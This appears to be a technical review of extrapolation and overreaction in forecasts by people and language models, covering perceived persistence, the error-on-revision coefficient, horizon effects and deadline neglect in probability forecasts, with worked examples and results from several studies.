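*Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. A computer generated each series from a first-order autoregressive process with a long-run average of zero and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. The researchers recruited 207 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned each person a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. They described the series to participants as a "stable random process" and showed them a chart of 40 past values. Participants forecast the next two values, saw the next value added to the chart, and forecast again, for 40 rounds.

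A perfect forecast earned 100 points, and a forecast that missed by 20 or more earned none. Since the shocks were equally likely to be positive or negative, the rational forecast, ρx(t), maximised the expected score. A rational forecaster could expect about 2,800 points in total, while the participants averaged 2,004. In a later experiment, reported in the paper's *Internet Appendix*, higher pay made no detectable difference to the bias or the scores, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

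### Estimating perceived persistence

To estimate perceived persistence, r, researchers regress the forecasts on the latest value the forecaster had seen:

forecast of x(t+1) = c + r·x(t) + residual

A rational forecaster has an r equal to ρ, and an extrapolator has a higher one.

Suppose the latest values in five rounds are 10, −20, 30, −10 and −10, and the forecasts are 8, −7, 12, −9 and −4. Both lists average zero, so the slope of the forecasts on the latest values is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared latest values, 710/1,600, or 0.44. If the series is pure noise, all five forecasts should have been zero. On average, this forecaster acts as if 44% of each deviation carried over to the next period. The fit is loose, since a value of −10 led to a forecast of −9 in one round and −4 in another.

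The word "perceived" shouldn't be taken too literally, because a forecaster who repeats the last value has an r of 1 without holding any view about persistence. The table compares this rule with the rational forecast and with diagnostic expectations of strength θ = 0.5.

| Forecaster | r at ρ = 0 | r at ρ = 0.5 | r at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repeats the last value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
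| Diagnostic, θ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |

The diagnostic figures follow from the size of the news. A shock of 10 changes the rational forecast of the next value by 10ρ, and a diagnostic forecaster adds a further θ × 10ρ. The latest shock accounts for a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of x(t), and older shocks account for the rest. The slope is therefore

r = ρ + θρ(1 − ρ²)

which at ρ = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.69.

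At ρ = 1 the diagnostic forecaster still exaggerates every shock, but in a long series old shocks make up nearly all of x(t), so the slope r approaches 1. An r of 1 on a random walk is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is rational.

### What people did

The next table compares people's perceived persistence with the persistence implied by two rules. The figures for people come from a 2021 draft of *Overreaction in Expectations* and from the appendix. The diagnostic column uses θ = 0.34, which best fits the participants' forecasts. The other rule, adaptive expectations, is an old economic model that forecasts a weighted average of the latest value and the forecaster's previous forecast. The best-fitting weights are 83% on the latest value and 17% on the previous forecast.

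| True persistence ρ | People | Diagnostic rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1 | about 1 | 1 | 1 |

People's forecasts overstated persistence most when the series was pure noise (ρ = 0), and the excess shrank steadily as ρ rose. Under the diagnostic rule, the excess is zero at ρ = 0 for any θ and peaks at a middling persistence. The observed excess of 0.45 at ρ = 0 is strong evidence that diagnostic expectations can't be the whole explanation. The adaptive rule doesn't fit either, because it barely responds to the true persistence, while people clearly responded to it, though not enough.

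The appendix also reports how much weight people put on each of the last five values. At ρ = 0 they put 0.45 on the latest value and almost nothing (0.03) on the one before. At ρ = 1 the weights were 1.16 and −0.19, so people expected the latest change to continue by roughly a sixth to a fifth of its size. A random walk has no trends, so this is an error, but a perceived persistence of about 1 does not reveal it.

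Pooling the six conditions also hides this fault. Afrouzi and colleagues fitted a rule that adds a share φ of the latest change to the latest value, and the best fit over all conditions was a φ of −0.07. The rule forces r to be near 1, and φ falls below zero because people's forecasts in the low-persistence conditions were much closer to the average than that allows. Someone diagnosing from the pooled forecasts could easily get the direction of the fault wrong and conclude that people expected recent changes to reverse slightly.

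### What comes easily to mind

Afrouzi and colleagues propose that people misjudge the long-run average of the series because the latest value is the easiest to bring to mind. They can draw on older values as well, but only with effort. The rational forecast for a series with average m is

ρx(t) + (1 − ρ)m

so someone who doesn't know m has to estimate it. If the estimate puts a weight w on the latest value and the rest on the true average of zero, perceived persistence becomes

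r = ρ + (1 − ρ)w

If w were one half, r would be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 at the six levels of persistence, always within 0.07 of people's r. The bias disappears at ρ = 1 because a random walk has no long-run average to misjudge. In the full model, w varies with ρ because the forecaster balances effort against accuracy when choosing how many older values to use. The average squared gap between the model's r and people's is 0.002, compared with 0.035 for the adaptive rule and 0.069 for the diagnostic rule.

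That is a much better fit to the averages, but not to individual forecasts. For forecasts one period ahead, the average squared gap between predicted forecasts and people's actual forecasts is 496.0 for the new model and 495.7 for the adaptive rule. Both typically miss by about 22 points, which is larger than a typical shock. People's answers varied a great deal for reasons that none of these rules capture.

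The researchers also tried to change what participants were thinking of when they made their forecasts. In one version of the task, the chart had a red line at zero. In another, before each forecast, participants had to click on the value from ten periods earlier. Both changes reduced the overreaction, as the account predicts.

Another experiment gives this account less support. The researchers told some participants that the long-run average was zero. If a wrong estimate of the average causes the bias, this should have removed most of it. The bias fell by about 30%, which was borderline statistically significant, and by only 20% after adjusting for participants' general optimism. People who have heard the average may still fail to keep it in mind while forecasting, but an account that includes this is hard to distinguish from the simpler idea that people give the latest value too much weight.

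For AI forecasters, the account is more useful as a source of experiments than as an explanation. A language model has all 40 values in its prompt and, unlike a person, needs no effort to recall them. The same curve of r against ρ could have a different cause, such as patterns in the financial writing the model was trained on. A researcher can state the average in the prompt, reorder the instructions or ask the model to compute the average first, and see which change lowers r.

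### Why the error-on-revision coefficient misleads here

Afrouzi and colleagues also regressed errors on revisions and found that b was more negative for less persistent series. This agrees with the results for r, but a smaller bias can give a b further from zero, as the case of pure noise shows.

Suppose ρ = 0 and a forecaster's perceived persistence is r. At time t it forecasts r·x(t) for the next value. One period earlier, its forecast of the same value was r²·x(t−1). Therefore

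revision: r·x(t) − r²·x(t−1)

error: x(t+1) − r·x(t)

The values of the series are unrelated to each other and have the same variance, V. The covariance of the error and the revision is −r²V, and the variance of the revision is (r² + r⁴)V. Dividing one by the other gives

b = −r²/(r² + r⁴) = −1/(1 + r²)

| Perceived persistence r | Forecast after a value of 20 | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | −0.55 |
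| 0.45 | 9 | −0.83 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.99 |

All three forecasts should have been zero. The forecaster in the last row is almost rational but has the most negative coefficient, because b is the error divided by the revision, and the revision shrinks along with the bias. A developer who halved a model's extrapolation from 0.9 to 0.45 would see b move further from zero and might wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

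If r is zero, there are no revisions and b doesn't exist. When r is close to zero, b is hard to estimate. Afrouzi and colleagues simulated diagnostic forecasters and found that the confidence intervals for b became very wide when persistence was below 0.5, while those for r stayed narrow throughout.

Perceived persistence has stricter requirements, however. The series must follow a first-order autoregressive process, and the forecaster must have no information beyond the series' past values. Inflation forecasts from a model that has read the news meet neither condition. A high r might then mean only that the latest inflation figure and the news pointed in the same direction. Despite its faults, b is still usable for such forecasts.

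### Could a rational learner make the same mistake?

The benchmark ρx(t) assumes that the forecaster knows ρ. The participants had to infer it from 40 values, so some of their apparent bias might be a reasonable response to limited data.

Afrouzi and colleagues tested this by running a least-squares regression on the same data, making each round's forecast from the values so far. The perceived persistence of these forecasts was about equal to the true persistence at every level. With 40 values of pure noise, an estimate of ρ has a standard error of about 0.16, but the errors go in both directions and largely cancel.

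This doesn't fully settle the matter, because a least-squares estimate can be negative, and a rational learner might have grounds to rule out negative persistence. If the learner starts out believing that every persistence between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it can only err upwards when the true persistence is 0. Its estimate would average about 0.14 after 40 values and about 0.10 after 80. A learner can therefore overestimate persistence without any flaw in reasoning, but these overestimates are less than a third of the 0.45 that people showed.

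Experience with other series could add to the bias. Many economic series are highly persistent, and someone who expected a persistence of 0.9 would need time to accept that a series was noise, with a persistence of 0. For their estimate to be 0.45 after 40 values, they would have to give their initial belief as much weight as those 40 values. The estimate should then have fallen to about 0.30 over the 40 forecasting rounds, but the gap between people's forecasts and the least-squares forecasts hardly changed. Learning probably explains some of the bias at low persistence, but not most of it.

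Telling people what kind of process generates the series also made little difference. The researchers repeated the task with 204 electrical engineering and computer science students at MIT and told some of them that the series was a first-order autoregressive process with a fixed persistence between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.2, perceived persistence was 0.56 without this information and 0.65 with it. At ρ = 0.6, the figures were 0.86 and 0.88. Neither difference was statistically significant.

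A researcher can test the learning explanation on a language model by giving it more data. Given 400 values of pure noise, a learner who rules out negative persistence would overestimate persistence by less than 0.05 on average. If the model's r stayed near 0.45 with that much data, the learning explanation would not account for it.

### Six models from 2023 and 2024

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave the task to six language models. According to the January 2026 draft, they generated 100 series at each of the six levels of persistence. The models received a chart image of the first 40 values, forecast the next two, and repeated this for five rounds with the earlier rounds still in the conversation.

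The researchers sorted the models by size. The larger models were GPT-4 (2023), Claude 3 Opus (2024) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024). Their perceived persistence was close to the true value at every level of persistence for forecasts one period ahead, but not for forecasts five periods ahead. The smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash (all 2024), exaggerated persistence much as people do, especially for the least persistent series.

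The near-rational forecasts are good evidence that 40 values are enough for a language model to avoid the mistake, at least one period ahead, but weaker evidence that size explains the larger models' advantage. GPT-4o was the newer model of its pair, so more recent training can't explain the advantage there, but the models also differ in design and in the data their developers used. The smaller models may also have been worse at reading numbers off a chart, and a model that can make out only the last few points will rely on them. Supplying the values as text would have ruled this out. All six models are at least two years old, and their successors could do better or worse.

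Bini and colleagues then told the larger models what the MIT students had been told, that the series was a first-order autoregressive process with a persistence between 0 and 1. The forecasts got worse, with perceived persistence rising further above the true value. The researchers suggest that even useful extra information can overload a model. For the least persistent series, some of the rise may be rational, because ruling out negative persistence should raise a rational estimate at ρ = 0 by about 0.14, as worked out above. That can't explain a large rise, or one at a middling persistence. A model might also recognise the textbook equation and use a typical textbook value instead of estimating one from the chart. Asking the model to state its estimate of ρ before forecasting would help to distinguish these explanations.

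The same study tested a role prompt that told models to think of themselves as rational investors. Across twelve models, it raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. The questions came from classic psychology experiments, not the forecasting task, so these results provide little evidence about extrapolation. Adding a four-step guide to rational choice didn't help further. Adding a summary of known human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29% on three questions about risky choices.

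### What Qwen3-32B was doing

Gao and colleagues supplied the values as text, so forecasting did not require reading a chart. They don't report perceived persistence for Qwen3-32B, but we can roughly estimate it from the standard deviation of its forecasts, which they do report.

The table lists those figures alongside the standard deviation of the series, 20/√(1 − ρ²), and the standard deviation of the rational forecast, which is ρ times as large. The last column gives b for a forecaster who always repeats the last value, which is −(1 − ρ)/2.

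| ρ | SD of series | SD of rational forecast | SD of Qwen3-32B's forecast | SD after fine-tuning | Qwen3-32B's b before fine-tuning | b from repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | −0.456 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | −0.448 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | −0.365 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | −0.362 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | −0.315 | −0.1 |

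Before fine-tuning, the model's forecasts varied about as much as the series did at every level of persistence, as one would expect if it mostly repeated the last value. If it did, its perceived persistence at ρ = 0 could have been as high as 0.94, about twice the figure for people. It could also have been lower, since some of the variation may have been unrelated to the last value.

The wording of Gao and colleagues' question may have encouraged this bias. They asked the model for the change from the latest value instead of the next value itself, reasoning that people looking at a chart also start from the last point. A model that answers "little change" has in effect repeated the last value. Asking for the next value directly would be easy and would show how much of the bias comes from the wording.

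Repeating the last value can't fully explain b, which is more negative than repetition would make it at every persistence above zero. The gap is widest at ρ = 1, where repeating the last value is the rational forecast and would make b zero, but b was −0.260. Qwen3-32B may have projected the latest change further, as people did on random walks. A warning against extrapolation brought b closer to zero at ρ = 1, which fits this explanation. Variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the series would also lower b. Regressing the forecasts on the last two values, as Afrouzi and colleagues did for people, could show whether the model was projecting changes.

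Fine-tuning on rational forecasts brought b close to zero, and the standard deviations suggest that this was a real improvement. For forecasts one period ahead, the standard deviations were close to the rational figures at every level of persistence. Forecasts two periods ahead did less well. At ρ = 0 they should all have been zero, but they averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 12.1.

The regression doesn't detect this, even though it uses those forecasts to calculate the revisions. If the newer forecast is rational, its error is unpredictable no matter how bad the earlier forecast was. So a b of zero is evidence only about the newer forecast, and a developer who wants to check the earlier one has to test it separately against the outcomes.

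### Extrapolating from returns that reverse

Nobody knows the true persistence of real share returns, so researchers compare the weights a forecaster puts on past returns with the weights that best predict later returns. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-4o in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, using 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a platform where people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the coming week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks after receiving their returns for the previous 12 weeks, without names or dates.

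Both people and GPT-4o gave higher ranks to stocks that had recently done well. GPT-4o put more than ten times as much weight on the latest week as on the week before, while people put about three times as much. Actual returns tended to reverse, so the stocks GPT-4o ranked highly tended to do worse. The model's rankings therefore went in the wrong direction, rather than exaggerating a real pattern.

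Memorised share prices are an unlikely explanation. In simulated contests, the weight on the latest week was 23.3 for dates before the end of GPT-4o's training period and 25.6 for dates after it. The weights also do not seem to reflect an assumption specific to shares, because they were very similar when the researchers presented the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flows.

Chen and colleagues also simulated returns with different degrees of persistence, making the test more like the Afrouzi experiment. GPT-4o's extrapolation was relatively stronger for less persistent series, as it is for people, and GPT-4o still extrapolated when a high return made a low one more likely next time. They tried several prompts to reduce the bias. The most effective one had GPT-4o reflect on a well-known study of investors' extrapolation and then rewrite its own instructions, which cut the bias by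 roughly 30%.

A ranking can show the direction of a bias but not its strength. A model that predicts one stock will beat another by a hundredth of a percentage point still has to rank it higher, and the task doesn't let the model answer that past returns don't predict future ones. So GPT-4o may have used recent returns as little more than a tie-breaker.

Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models when they asked about the direction of the whole US market over the next six months. The answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and 0.67. Bini and colleagues, however, got near-rational forecasts from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The market question allowed only "up", "down" or "no change" and covered a longer period, so the two results may not conflict. But they are a reason not to assume that a model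 which handles artificial series well will do the same with financial data.

Gao and colleagues avoided the problem with rankings by asking Qwen3-32B for numbers. They gave it 12 months of returns for companies in the S&P 500 index, again without names or dates, and collected 51,724 forecasts of the next month's return for 2016 to 2024. Each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.39 points. In the actual data, an extra point was followed by a return about 0.05 points lower the next month, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Telling the model to be a rational investor increased the effect on its forecasts from 0.39 to 0.43 points, and warning it about extrapolation reduced the effect to 0.23.

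The researchers then fine-tuned the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. Its weight on the latest month became −0.12, so it predicted reversals. Higher forecasts had tended to precede lower returns, but after fine-tuning they tended to precede higher ones. Fine-tuning therefore improved the forecasts for later years, though they explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns that remained after allowing for differences between companies and months. The new weight is also more than twice as large as the actual reversal in the test period, which suggests that the model may have learned to predict reversals that are too large.

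The fine-tuned model had also acquired an upward bias. Its forecasts averaged 2.9% a month, while actual returns and the original model's forecasts both averaged 1.1%. A constant bias doesn't affect the weights on past returns, so a developer who checked only for extrapolation would have missed it.

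## How errors change with the forecast horizon

A forecaster that overestimates the persistence of a series makes predictable errors whose size depends on the forecast horizon. If the true persistence is ρ but the forecaster acts as if it were r, it predicts r^h x(t) for h periods ahead, where x(t) is the current value. The rational forecast is ρ^h x(t), so the predictable part of the forecaster's error is (ρ^h − r^h)x(t). The table gives the weights on x(t) when ρ = 0.6 and r = 0.8.

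| Horizon | Rational weight | Forecaster's weight | Excess | Forecaster's weight as a multiple of the rational one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 17.8 |

If the series is 50 points above its average, this forecaster's prediction is 10 points too high one period ahead, about 15 too high three periods ahead and 5 too high ten periods ahead. The error shrinks at long horizons because the forecaster's prediction and the correct one both eventually return to the average. A forecaster that treats the series as a random walk never predicts that return, so its error keeps growing towards 50 points.

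This fault is hard to detect from the total error. With shocks that have a standard deviation of 20, the rational forecaster's typical error rises from 20 points at one period to 24.9 at five, because more shocks can occur before the outcome. The other forecaster's error rises by nearly the same amount, from 20.6 to 25.7. A researcher can find the fault by regressing the errors on the current value separately at each horizon.

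### Larger models at five periods

The larger models that Bini and colleagues tested made close to rational forecasts one period ahead but exaggerated persistence five periods ahead, especially for the least persistent series. The researchers note that people's forecasts also get more biased at longer horizons.

The models may have produced this result by compounding ρ too little. One wrong belief about persistence can't explain it, because a model that used the right ρ for the next period and compounded it correctly would also be right five periods ahead. In the extreme case of too little compounding, a forecaster would put the same weight on the current value at every horizon. If that weight were 0.6, its perceived persistence per period would be 0.6 at one period, 0.84 at three and 0.90 at five. A forecaster that consistently believed in a persistence of 0.8 would show 0.8 throughout,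 so asking for forecasts at every horizon from one to five periods would distinguish the two faults.

The five-period bias may also look larger than it is. Bini and colleagues convert the weight on the current value into a persistence per period by taking its fifth root, which magnifies small errors when the true persistence is low. At ρ = 0, a weight of just 0.03 becomes a perceived persistence of 0.50, although it raises the forecast by only 0.6 when the current value is 20. At ρ = 0.8, the same excess weight moves the estimate from 0.80 to 0.81. The conversion could therefore be part of the reason the bias appears concentrated in the least persistent series, and the raw weights would better measure how much the bias affected the forecasts.

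### Early drift and later reversal in share prices

The horizon also matters in the finance research that inspired these tests. In *A model of investor sentiment*, Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny (1998) review evidence that share prices underreact to news over roughly 1 to 12 months and overreact to long runs of similar news over 3 to 5 years. As an example of underreaction, shares with the most positive earnings surprises beat those with the most negative ones by a risk-adjusted 4.2% over the 60 trading days after the announcement. Over longer periods the pattern reverses, and shares with very poor five-year returns go on to do much better than shares with very high ones.

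Barberis and colleagues explain both findings with an investor who switches between two wrong models. In their theory, a company's earnings follow a random walk, so the next change is equally likely to be up or down. The investor believes that earnings are always in one of two regimes, one where a change is likely to reverse and another where it is likely to continue. The investor correctly updates the probability of each regime after each change, but never considers a random walk.

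Suppose the investor thinks a change has a 25% chance of being repeated in the reversing regime and a 75% chance in the trending one. The investor also thinks the reversing regime has a 90% chance of continuing into the next period and the trending regime a 70% chance, and so expects the reversing regime to hold three quarters of the time over the long run. If the investor starts by putting a 75% probability on the reversing regime, a run of good surprises has the following effect.

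| Good surprises in a row | Investor's probability of another | True probability | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 50% | +0.125 |
| 2 | 45% | 50% | +0.05 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 52.5% | 50% | −0.025 |
| 5 | 53.6% | 50% | −0.036 |

After one good surprise, the investor expects a partial reversal, so the price rises too little. After four or five, the investor expects more good news, so the price is too high. The theory rests on psychological evidence that people revise their beliefs too slowly after single pieces of evidence but see patterns in random sequences. As Barberis and colleagues acknowledge, that evidence doesn't establish how long a run must be before overreaction begins, so the theory can fit a reversal at many different dates.

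Explaining the early drift may not require two regimes. In data from 2,626 companies, the year-over-year change in quarterly earnings had a correlation of 0.34 with the same measure one quarter later, 0.19 after two quarters and 0.06 after three. Investors who treated earnings as a random walk would miss this continuation and underreact. Some economists attribute the long-run reversal to risk. The two-regime theory is easier to test on a language model, because a researcher can generate random walks that end in runs of different lengths and check whether the forecast errors change sign as the runs get longer.

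### Slow information with exaggerated persistence

Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, propose a different combination: noisy private information and exaggerated persistence. Soon after a shock, the noise makes the average forecast move too little. Once forecasters have worked out what happened, they expect its effects to last too long.

In the next table, a shock of 100 hits a series with a persistence of 0.6. Under slow information, the average estimate of the current value closes 40% of the gap between the expected and actual values each period. Under exaggerated persistence, forecasters believe the persistence is 0.8. The last three columns give the average error of one-period-ahead forecasts.

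| Periods after the shock | Actual value | Slow information only | Exaggerated persistence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +36 | −20 | +28 |
| 2 | 36 | +13 | −12 | +1 |
| 3 | 22 | +5 | −7 | −7 |
| 4 | 13 | +2 | −4 | −7 |
| 5 | 8 | +1 | −3 | −6 |

Only the combination makes the error change sign. If the forecasters learned much faster, the errors would be negative from the start.

Angeletos and colleagues looked for this change of sign in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2017. They tracked the errors in median three-quarter-ahead forecasts after the shocks that account for most of the cyclical movement in unemployment and inflation. The errors were positive at first, then crossed zero about four quarters after the shock for unemployment and six for inflation. Each forecast was made three quarters before its outcome, so some of the early errors come from forecasts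 made before the shock and were unavoidable. The same gap means that unemployment forecasts made only two quarters after the shock were already overshooting. The evidence for inflation is weaker, and nearly disappeared when the researchers identified the shock differently.

The error-on-revision coefficient, b, can hide this pattern because it combines the errors from all periods after a shock into one number. For unemployment, the early errors dominated, so b was +0.74 for the median forecast, which on its own suggests only underreaction. Plotting the average error against the time since the news would have shown both phases.

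Opposite faults can also cancel at a particular horizon. In the example with both faults, the average estimate of the current value right after the shock is 40, when the true value is 100. Forecasts made then are 28 points too low for the next period, 1 point too low for three periods ahead and 5 points too high for five periods ahead. A developer who tested only the three-period forecasts would conclude that nothing was wrong. Angeletos and colleagues found a partial version of this in the survey, where forecasters underestimated the initial rise in unemployment but expected it to fade more slowly than it did.

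In Barberis and colleagues' theory, investors overreact only after a run of news in the same direction, while in Angeletos and colleagues' theory, forecasters can overshoot after a single shock. The second theory is the more plausible explanation for overreaction by an AI forecaster whose searches find important articles late.

### The same rule in different environments

In both theories, a second assumption explains the early underreaction. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* uses a simpler rule in which forecasters expect the current value to continue at every horizon.

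The table applies the rule to two invented series, one that builds up before it fades and one that fades steadily. Each forecast is for two periods ahead.

| Period of forecast | Building series: forecast | Outcome | Error | Fading series: forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | +3 | 16 | 4 | −12 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

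The rule produces delayed overreaction in the series that builds and immediate overreaction in the one that fades. The paper reports both patterns after news that raised oil prices by 10%. US output fell gradually for nearly twelve quarters. Forecasters at first expected output a year later to be 0.1% lower, when it turned out 0.3% lower, but after about twelve quarters they were too pessimistic. They overreacted immediately when forecasting consumer prices, whose response to the news faded from the start.

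This weakens the case for slow information. Angeletos and colleagues call a change of sign "smoking-gun" evidence for their combination of slow information and extrapolation, but that conclusion depends on the series fading steadily after a shock. In their own data, unemployment peaked about three quarters after the shock, so extrapolation alone could have produced some of this pattern. The oil results come from average forecasts after one kind of shock, so they don't rule out slow information either. Testing a language model on artificial series could separate the explanations. If its errors change sign even when the series fades steadily and the prompt contains all past values, simple extrapolation is not enough to explain them.

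The environment can also determine whether a fixed rule overreacts or underreacts. Kremer and colleagues hypothesised in a 2011 study that people overreact in stable environments and underreact in unstable ones, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which sets up both environments for language models. In the stable one, demand varies around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 10, and the best long-run forecast gives the latest value almost no weight. In the unstable one, the level also shifts each period, with a standard deviation of 40, and the best forecast moves about 94% of the way from the previous forecast to the latest value. A forecaster that always moves halfway would overreact in the first environment and underreact in the second.

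Repeating the last value is sometimes the right long-range forecast. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) found that a random-walk model was reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead for series that seem to have no fixed average. For series that return to an average, a first-order autoregressive model worked well. A developer should therefore check what kind of series the forecaster faced before treating a long-range forecast that repeats the last value as a fault.

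### Probabilities with a deadline

For yes-or-no questions, the horizon often appears as a deadline, as in "Will the minister resign by 30 June?" If the event can happen at any time, its probability should depend on how much time is left. The hazard is the chance that the event happens in a given period if it hasn't happened already. With a constant monthly hazard p, the chance that it happens within n months is

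P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A 10% chance over one month therefore implies a chance of 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, over six months. The table compares these probabilities with the forecasts of a model that answers 25% whatever the deadline.

| Deadline | Warranted probability | Model's answer | Average error | Monthly hazard implied by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 25% | −0.15 | 25% |
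| 3 months | 27% | 25% | +0.02 | 9% |
| 6 months | 47% | 25% | +0.22 | 5% |
| 12 months | 72% | 25% | +0.47 | 2% |

The errors rise from negative to positive as the deadline gets further away. The last column, which a researcher can calculate without waiting for outcomes, falls from 25% to 2%. A researcher can also check the forecaster by asking about one deadline repeatedly as it approaches. If the event doesn't happen and the hazard stays at 10% a month, the forecast should fall from 47% with six months left to 27% with three and 10% with one.

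A falling implied hazard isn't proof of a flaw, because the forecaster may be unsure what the hazard is. Suppose it gives even odds to a monthly hazard of 20% and a hazard of zero. Its one-month forecast is 10%, but its six-month forecast is 37%, not the 47% that a constant 10% hazard would give, because each month without the event makes the zero hazard more likely. Real hazards also change, and many events are tied to a schedule. For example, extending the horizon by a month with no election doesn't make an election result more likely. A model might also put too much probability on particular dates, which would distort the implied hazard around them.

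Without assumptions about the hazard, the only firm requirement is that the probability must not fall when the deadline moves later. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that systems based on language models usually answer related questions separately, without enforcing even this consistency. One remedy is to forecast a hazard for each period and calculate the probability for every deadline from those hazards. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (2026) proves that this method can never give a later deadline a lower probability, and that the error at any deadline is at most the sum of the errors in the hazards. If the true weekly hazard is 0.9% and the model estimates 1.1%, the six-month forecast is off by about 4 percentage points, within the limit of 5.2. The forecasts will still be wrong at every deadline if the model has the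 wrong hazard, even though they are consistent with each other.

### Questions that resolve early

Even a perfect forecaster can appear to neglect deadlines if the researcher collects the data too soon. If 100 events each have a monthly hazard of 10% and a deadline in twelve months, the correct forecast for each is 72%. After one month, about ten have happened and the other 90 questions are still open. All the resolved questions have the answer "yes", so their average error (outcome minus forecast) is +0.28. Questions with one-month deadlines have all resolved by then and show no such bias. The forecaster therefore seems to underestimate the probability of events with long deadlines, as a model that ignored deadlines would.

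Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had a deadline after the date of data collection, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. The remedy is to exclude every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if it has already resolved. The same exclusion applies to training data, because a model trained on whatever questions have resolved so far would learn to assign probabilities that are too high to events with long deadlines.

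Researchers should also measure the horizon to the posted deadline, because the actual resolution date is part of the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a test that gave the model only the market's original closing date, even when the event happened earlier. A chart of accuracy by time to actual resolution, like the one Yang and colleagues published for prediction markets, can show how quickly forecasts improve as news arrives, but not whether a model used the deadline properly.

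Human forecasters may also have a reason to report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. According to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), those who care more about scores they receive soon will give extra weight to early outcomes. A deadline question can resolve "yes" and be scored long before it can resolve "no", so an impatient forecaster may gain from reporting too high a probability.

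### What the tests of language models measured

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate deadline neglect in language models. ForecastBench comes close because it has eight horizons, but Bastani and colleagues broke down its results by question type, not horizon. Many of its dataset questions also ask whether a value will be higher on a given date. That probability can rationally fall as the date moves later, so the rule for deadlines doesn't apply to them.

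*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports accuracy by horizon for events in a simulated world that advances in turns. Averaged over nine selected models, the Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to a peak of 0.287 at the fifth of seven horizons, and was 0.264 at 210 turns. The error of the numerical forecasts grew by a factor of 4.8 over the same range. The models answered questions about the current state of the world almost perfectly, so misreading the reports is an unlikely cause of the errors.

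Error should rise with the horizon because the distant future is harder to predict. But a rational forecaster should on average do at least as well as the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The models did worse than that at the longest horizon, which suggests that their probabilities were too extreme or tilted in the wrong direction. Exaggerated persistence or a failure to become less confident as the horizon grew could cause this, but the averages can't separate these explanations.

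Two other benchmarks include questions about when an event will happen. *WorldReasoner* (2026) gives these answers no probability score and marks them correct only if they match the actual period exactly, so a model that is off by one month gets the same mark as one that is off by five years. *Introducing FOReCAst* (2025) found that models' confidence was poorly calibrated overall, but that finding alone doesn't show how their probabilities change with the deadline.

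Research outside forecasting offers only hints. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that seven open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, represent time horizons internally on a roughly logarithmic scale. A model that ignores a deadline may therefore still represent it internally. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), models imitating respondents to a retirement survey barely distinguished between neighbouring planning periods, such as "next year" and "next few years". The models were guessing other people's preferences, so this is weak evidence about how they would handle a deadline.

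In a simple, direct test, a researcher could describe a machine that has a 10% chance of failing each month, ask in separate conversations for the chance that it fails within one, three, six and twelve months, and compare the answers with the correct probabilities. The researcher could then ask about real events with the same deadlines. If a model passes the machine test but gives nearly the same answer for every real deadline, it can do the arithmetic but fails to apply it to real events.

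## Predictable changes of mind: tests that need no outcomes

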